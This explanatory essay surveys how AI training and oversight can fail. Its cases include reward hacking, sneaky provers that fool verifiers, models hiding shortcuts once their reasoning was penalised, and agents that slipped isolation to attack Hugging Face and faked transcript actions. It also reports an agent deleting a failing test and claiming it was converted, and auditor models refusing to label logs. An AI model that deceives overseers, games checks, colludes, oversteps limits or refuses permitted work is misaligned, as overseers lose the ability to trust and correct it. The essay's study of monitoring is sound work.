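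Training reinforces whatever raises the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. If the shop's test were the only source of reward, a coding agent could likewise learn to return 3 April whenever the input is 03/04/2026, without looking up any supplier's date format. Researchers call this reward hacking. When the checker is a language model, an answer can score well because it is right, clear or merely persuasive.

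The earlier calculation of false acceptances used fixed error rates for the verifier, but training can change them. In the example where the base model was right 30% of the time, the verifier accepted 41% of all answers. If training only made wrong answers as convincing as right ones, the verifier would accept 90% of all answers, but the model would still be right 30% of the time.

### Right answers that people struggle to check

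Training a model against a checker may have side effects even when the checker judges answers reliably. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems, using a program that rewarded only a correct final answer (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

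In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, and also took longer to judge them. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model often got wrong, where a human check is most useful.

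### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier scores them. The game aims for two properties:

- Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

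Soundness is stricter than the low false acceptance rate discussed earlier, because it covers wrong answers written to deceive as well as ordinary mistakes.

Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The researchers know the right answers, so they can label the examples.
2. The prover receives new problems with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky, chosen at random. It writes several solutions to each.
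3. In the helpful role, the prover earns more for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns more for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. In both roles, a solution that scores below the average of its batch gets a flat penalty.
4. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Both models then restart from their original weights, and only the training data carries over.

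The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna is 9 but then gave five times nine as 36. After three rounds, its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and so gave the father's age as 75. Contractors also found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

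By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written derivations. The helpful prover was also much more accurate than the original model, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. This 20-point gap is the legibility tax, the accuracy that a model gives up so that others can check its work.

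The size of the verifier mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions ended up accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happened because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

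The trained verifiers were only approximately sound. The researchers trained separate attackers against the finished verifiers, including one rewarded only for getting a high score. These attackers could fool the thousandth-size verifier until the fourth round. After the initial round, none fooled a verifier ten times larger within the 8,000 training steps allowed. This is evidence that the larger verifier resists these particular attacks when the attackers get limited training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts these games with Self-Proving Models, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer and has to be sound against every prover. Like a formal proof checker, this method needs a task whose rules someone can write down.

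### A translator for the solver's work

The tax may arise because one model in the game must both find the answer and explain it to a weaker reader. Kim and Lee split these jobs between two models. They trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

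The translator also has two roles. As the faithful translator, it must keep the solver's final answer and argue for it convincingly. As the sneaky translator, it receives the correct answer and must argue for a different one. If the solver was wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for being unusually convincing, which discourages it from making errors look good.

Translating the solutions barely lowered the score. On 1,024 school word problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. A model that Kim and Lee trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

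The comparison probably makes the translator look better than it is. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution immediately, whereas the translator started from a complete solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of prior reasoning may be another main cause of the prover's low score. A fairer comparison would be with a single model that reasons first and then writes its proof.

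Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so it is also unclear how much easier the translations are to check. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. But the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator kept the wrong answer on nearly all of those. In those cases, a tidy layout would be a disadvantage if it made readers less suspicious.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of translations met this definition. The reward doesn't compare the steps, so if the solver reached 45 for the father's age through two errors that cancelled out, the translator could replace them with a correct calculation and still receive the full reward.

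The correct calculation is more useful to a reader who only wants to know whether 45 is right, because a valid derivation supports the answer no matter how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues defend this view of legibility, which they distinguish from explainability, meaning an account of how the model actually reasoned. They argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high.

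That argument works for mathematics, but the shop was investigating what had happened. A translator might give a sensible reason for searching only the folder for order imports when the agent's own reasoning contained none. The shop would then have a clear explanation of a decision the agent never made. To make the translation reflect the original steps, the reward would have to compare the two texts. Even then, the translation could be only as informative as the solver's text, which can also be incomplete, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates.

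### Judges without an answer key

Both versions of the game depend on known answers, which most practical tasks lack. For those tasks, developers may ask a judge model whether an answer is right and train on its verdict. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using school word problems that had an answer key but hiding the key from both the judge and the model being trained.

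Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself. Training then made it more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring a fixed output format that suppressed the model's reasoning. This left many wrong answers for training to work on. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy against the hidden answer key went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

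A control run that rewarded matches with the answer key raised accuracy by about 3 points and left the judge's leniency unchanged, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method. The newly accepted wrong answers were neatly structured, shorter on average than the earlier ones, and contained faulty arithmetic, so the inflation wasn't a formatting trick either.

Judges that had played no part in the training also became more likely to accept the model's wrong answers:

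| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the panel, whose final rate averaged 65% across three runs. The results were worse when the panel's verdict was the reward, with the panel accepting 73% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepting 85%. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If so, every judge will accept an answer that looks plausible enough, and no rule for combining their votes can prevent that.

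The more often the model is wrong, the further the share of answers the judge accepts can rise above the share that are right. If the model is right with probability p, this gap can be at most 1 − p. In the main experiment the limit was 79 percentage points, and the gap reached 73.5. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap was only 9 points in the one run tested. Even at low accuracy the effect is not inevitable. It appeared in three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge.

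Making the judge answer first largely solved the problem. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer independently. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could see the other answer throughout. Zhang and Shrestha gave reviewers a similar instruction, but it didn't help because the reviewers often copied the draft when committing to an answer. Zhou's judge had an easier task, since it could solve 93% of these problems alone.

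The same rule helped less on programming problems, which the judges were worse at solving. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it cut the gap between the share of programs accepted and the share that were correct from 38 to 23 points. The gap grew slightly with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The rule therefore requires a judge that could have answered the question itself. When Zhou used such a judge as the training reward, there were no false acceptances, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

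Those programming tests involved no training. The system generated 16 programs per problem and picked one that the judge rated highly. With Qwen3-1.7B as both writer and judge, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the selected one, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had shown the same weakness when it ranked too many solutions. Searching hard enough for a high score can therefore cause the same problem as training for one.

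Two later papers show that judge-based training can work. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) corrected a judge's biases and calibrated its confidence using about a hundred labelled examples. Training on the judge's scores then improved a model about as much as training on the answer key, with no sign of reward hacking. On 1,758 problems that the base model mostly failed, training on the judge's scores still helped, but less than training on the key. The judge also became overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. This agrees with Zhou's finding that the risk is greatest where the model is usually wrong.

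In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learned to estimate whether an answer came from a collection of good ones, and it kept learning as the model improved. Training with this estimate as the only reward matched or beat training with checkable rewards in arithmetic, code and chemistry. Like the verifier in the prover-verifier game, and unlike Zhou's judges, this judge had a chance to learn from each new kind of bad answer. But it rewards answers for resembling the good ones. The method also produced abstracts for grant applications, which human experts took for genuine more often than they did abstracts from leading models, but an abstract can seem genuine without describing good science.

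### A penalty that reached the reasoning text

A checker can also read a model's reasoning text, and a developer may be tempted to penalise any sign of cheating there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning text.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the training run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

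Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts and the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves. The shortcuts the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model took more shortcuts and mentioned fewer of them.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

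OpenAI has the same policy and has also accidentally broken it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that reasoning text was exposed to grading in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear decline in how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

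Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with the conclusion, but pointed out that the tests would have caught only a large or general effect. A model might have stopped mentioning some rare but alarming goal without any change in its overall score. The results may differ from those of Google's run because the graders were checking for different things. Google's penalty was for shortcuts, so it applied directly to any mention of one, while OpenAI found little sign that access to the reasoning had changed its graders' scores.

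The shop's date function shows why it matters whether a penalty falls on the code or on the reasoning. Suppose an agent in training writes in its reasoning that it will just return 3 April for the test date, and then does so. A second test with a different date would catch this in the code. The agent would lose reward whatever it wrote in its reasoning, and the surest way to get it back would be to read dates properly. If the penalty falls on the reasoning instead, the agent can avoid it by leaving out one sentence. The code would still pass the original test, and the developer would lose the clue that the test was too weak.

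*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents when training pressure is light. But developers have no reliable way to know in advance how much pressure is too much.

Rewarding only outputs doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. Redwood notes that training on outputs can also change the reasoning text. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with a common penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting version, learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. This happened even though the penalty wasn't aimed at admissions of cheating.

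In the 2024 prover-verifier game, the verifier scored the same text in which the model worked out its answer, so training put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the working from the proof, and Kim and Lee do this with a translator. The verifier scores only the translation, so the solver is not rewarded for making its working look more convincing. An overseer can check the answer using the translation but would need the solver's original text to investigate a suspected shortcut, so the operator has to keep both.

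## Overseers who read through another model

An operator who keeps every transcript still needs someone to read them, and a large run can produce more text than any team of people could read. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a test of hacking ability. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how they did it, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, and about 65 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length.

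Overseers have models do much of the reading. These models can find events that nobody would otherwise have noticed, but the overseer mostly learns about those events from the model's description and depends on it being accurate.

### Summaries of reasoning text

Operators who use Claude or Codex see a model's reasoning at best as a summary, which they can't compare with the original.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks what an overseer might see by how close it is to the model's computation. Internal activity is closest, followed by the raw reasoning text, a summary or filtered version of it, and the explanation in the user's interface. Each step can lose information. A summary may leave out doubts, abandoned attempts and corrections, which an overseer would need in order to judge how sure the model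 was. It may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the original doesn't support.

Suppose the online shop's agent had written in its reasoning that the date function was probably used only for order imports, though it hadn't checked. A summariser might shorten this to "The function is used only for order imports." The developer would then mistake the guess for a finding and have no reason to check the returns page.

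Li and colleagues argue that summaries can do this, but they didn't measure how often it happens. They tested only internal activity and raw reasoning text from open-weight models, and left providers' summaries to future work. Anyone who runs an open-weight model could test the effect of summaries by giving one monitor the raw reasoning and another the summary, then counting the problems each one catches.

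The harm done by a poor summary depends on whether the reasoning contained anything useful. In one of Li's experiments, a monitor correctly identified when a hint that appealed to authority had changed a model's answer. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so even a very bad summary of the reasoning would have omitted nothing the monitor needed.

### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

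METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for patterns and pick out a small number of passages for people to read. Many of these agents managed subagents. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off safety filters that had interfered with analysing a hacking incident. An auditor without the company's cooperation could not have worked this way, even with all the transcripts.

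The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which created a second reading problem. Their reports were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. One of its reasons was that the attacker had "approval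 from the board", which, as Semafor points out, was the unauthorised message board where the agents were planning the attack.

METR warns that the agents it used to investigate the incident probably made other errors that nobody caught, and that their biases probably influenced the investigators' impressions. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using a model to report on copies of itself that had cooperated in an attack. The investigators didn't notice their agents lying, but aren't confident that they would have.

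METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so without the analysis agents the investigators would have left most of the text unread.

### How often AI auditors are right

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well models find misbehaviour in transcripts. The study used a METR collection of agent runs that people had already labelled, and looked for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

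The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest runs. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. Every auditor flagged one easy case, in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work to always give a passing grade, and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would believe every submission.

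The sandbagging result may not apply to real cases, because most sandbagging in collections like this one comes from models that researchers told to do badly. The researchers then removed mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson think a different prompt might have worked, but they kept METR's original wording to keep the results comparable.

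Serious misbehaviour seems to be rare in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a judge model to read 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. The judge found severe cases of agents evading review in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

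Suppose 2% of 100,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, and an auditor catches 80% of it while flagging 5% of the honest sessions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flags are right. OpenTools gives a similar result, with three false alarms for every two real catches. The auditor is still useful, because reading 6,500 sessions is much less work than reading 100,000, but 400 cases remain among the sessions that nobody reads. Making the auditor flag sessions more readily would catch some of those but add more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

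An imperfect auditor can give a good estimate of the total because its errors can be subtracted. If it catches a share c of the misbehaviour and flags a share a of the honest sessions, and it flags a share F of all sessions, then the share that contains misbehaviour is

(F − a) / (c − a).

In the example this is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), which gives the correct 2% without anyone knowing which flags were right. But the estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate, a. If the auditor flagged 6% of honest sessions rather than 5%, the same 6,500 flags would mean that only about 0.7% of sessions contained misbehaviour. Someone therefore has to measure a on sessions like the ones under audit.

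Zhang took particular care to avoid false positives among the severe cases. Claude Fable wrote detailed instructions for the judge from a description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, and people reviewed and, where necessary, rewrote them. The instructions included worked examples from sessions that someone had checked, and the judge had to mark close decisions as tough calls.

In one case from the study, a reader of the whole session could catch a false report that a user who read only the closing message would have believed. The agent was updating a set of tests. It deleted one that was failing, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted.

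### Translating internal activity into text

An auditor that reads transcripts can find only what they contain. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned about models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

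One response is to have a model put another model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models to do this at Anthropic:

1. A program records an activation, which is a vector that the target model computes as it works.
2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives the vector and writes a description of it.
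3. The reconstructor, another copy, receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector.
4. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring the reconstructed vector closer to the original.

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so training favours informative descriptions. But the reward doesn't require a description to be true, or to mean the same thing to a person as to the reconstructor. A false detail doesn't lower the reward if it leaves the reconstructed vector unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but they found that descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested.

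Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so in its written reasoning. The researchers supported their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. They also gave the descriptions to auditing agents, which did better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. In that arrangement, one model translates the activity and another interprets the translation, so an error by either can mislead the overseer.

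Anthropic's team has made translation of this kind a larger part of its work because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. According to Lindsey, such tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Who checks the reader

If an overseer can't trust one model without reading its transcripts, a second model that reads them seems to need a reader too, and so on without end. *Who Audits the Auditors?* is about an awkward version of this problem, in which an AI system makes its auditor less independent just by explaining its own point of view. METR's experience suggests this can happen even when nobody is trying to persuade the auditor, since reading the transcripts was often enough to make GPT-5.6 Sol see events as the attackers did.

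Checking a random sample of a reader's findings is often enough, which avoids the hopeless regress of having to check every reader in full. If 5% of a reader's findings were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. So a person who checks 60 randomly chosen findings against the original transcripts and finds no errors has good evidence that the error rate is below 5%.

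Some of METR's checks were of this kind. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board, tried to find the action that had written each one, and estimated from the results that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also compared their reconstructed timestamps with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. These checks had definite answers, but it was much harder to check whether an analysis agent had described another agent's motives fairly, because short passages made little sense without a lot of surrounding context.

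Sampling is also much better at exposing false alarms than missed cases. In the earlier example, three quarters of the flagged sessions are honest, so a person who reads a few will soon notice the false alarms. The 400 missed cases are spread over 93,500 sessions, so finding one would take about 234 readings on average. A spot check also assumes that the original transcript is genuine. METR estimates that agents had faked at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts, by running a different command from the one recorded. The fakes it found were small and obvious experiments, but neither a model nor a person can learn from a transcript alone what a successful fake has removed.

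Researchers can count an auditor's misses when they plant the behaviour themselves, because they know where it is. When Anthropic tested its audit process on three saboteur models, the automated auditor identified one on its own. A human auditor caught the other two with the help of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The automated scores evidently led the human to useful transcripts, even though the automated auditor had missed what they meant.

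Models also make it practical to repeat such tests. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes running many copies of an auditing agent from the same starting point, which would be nearly impossible with human experts. If copies with a new tool succeed more often than copies without it, the tool probably helps.

Planted cases are still useful only to the extent that they resemble real misbehaviour, and auditors, like other models, can learn to satisfy a checker without being right. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors to find behaviours hidden in other models' instructions. With some rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. The researchers also had to include models with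 nothing hidden in them to keep false positives low. After this training, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Rosu and Wang also cite earlier research in which production auditing systems largely failed against models that researchers had hardened to resist them.

Using several readers helps only if they make different mistakes, and even models from different companies make many of the same ones. METR's second analysis agent made the account of the malicious code change less accurate. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws, and gave each juror the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. The jury marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one in which hidden null characters in a text would cause a program to write past the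 end of its memory, which was impossible because every function involved stopped at the same character. Under stricter rules, the jury called almost none of the analyses correct. Human experts did better with the same material. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two people who judged one model's analyses scored 0.56 with each other, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either.

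An overseer can depend less on a reader's judgment if each finding comes with a citation a person can follow. Transluce links its example of the deleted test to the full transcript, so anyone can check what the agent did. In the online shop, a model could go through the subagents' logs and list every folder they searched, with the line number of each command. The developer could confirm the list in a few minutes. The model couldn't report the contents of the main agent's brief, because the shop has the brief only as ciphertext.

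Like spot checks of flagged sessions, citations support what the reader reported but don't reveal what it left out. Checking them also requires access to the original. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so outsiders must rely on paraphrases for the rest. A user who reads a provider's summary of reasoning usually can't check any of it. Translations of internal activity are even harder to check, because the original is a list of numbers that no person can read, so a description can only be tested against other evidence.

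*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a research plan that Transluce published in July, proposes training a model whose answers people could test. The model would turn a question about another model into a criterion that an experiment can check, then produce data that meet it. For example, if an overseer asks when a model sandbags, the oversight model might return prompts on which that model does worse than it can. The overseer could run those prompts without trusting the oversight model. Some questions will be harder to treat this way. For instance, no set of prompts can prove that a model never sandbags, even though a set can prove that it does so in some situations.
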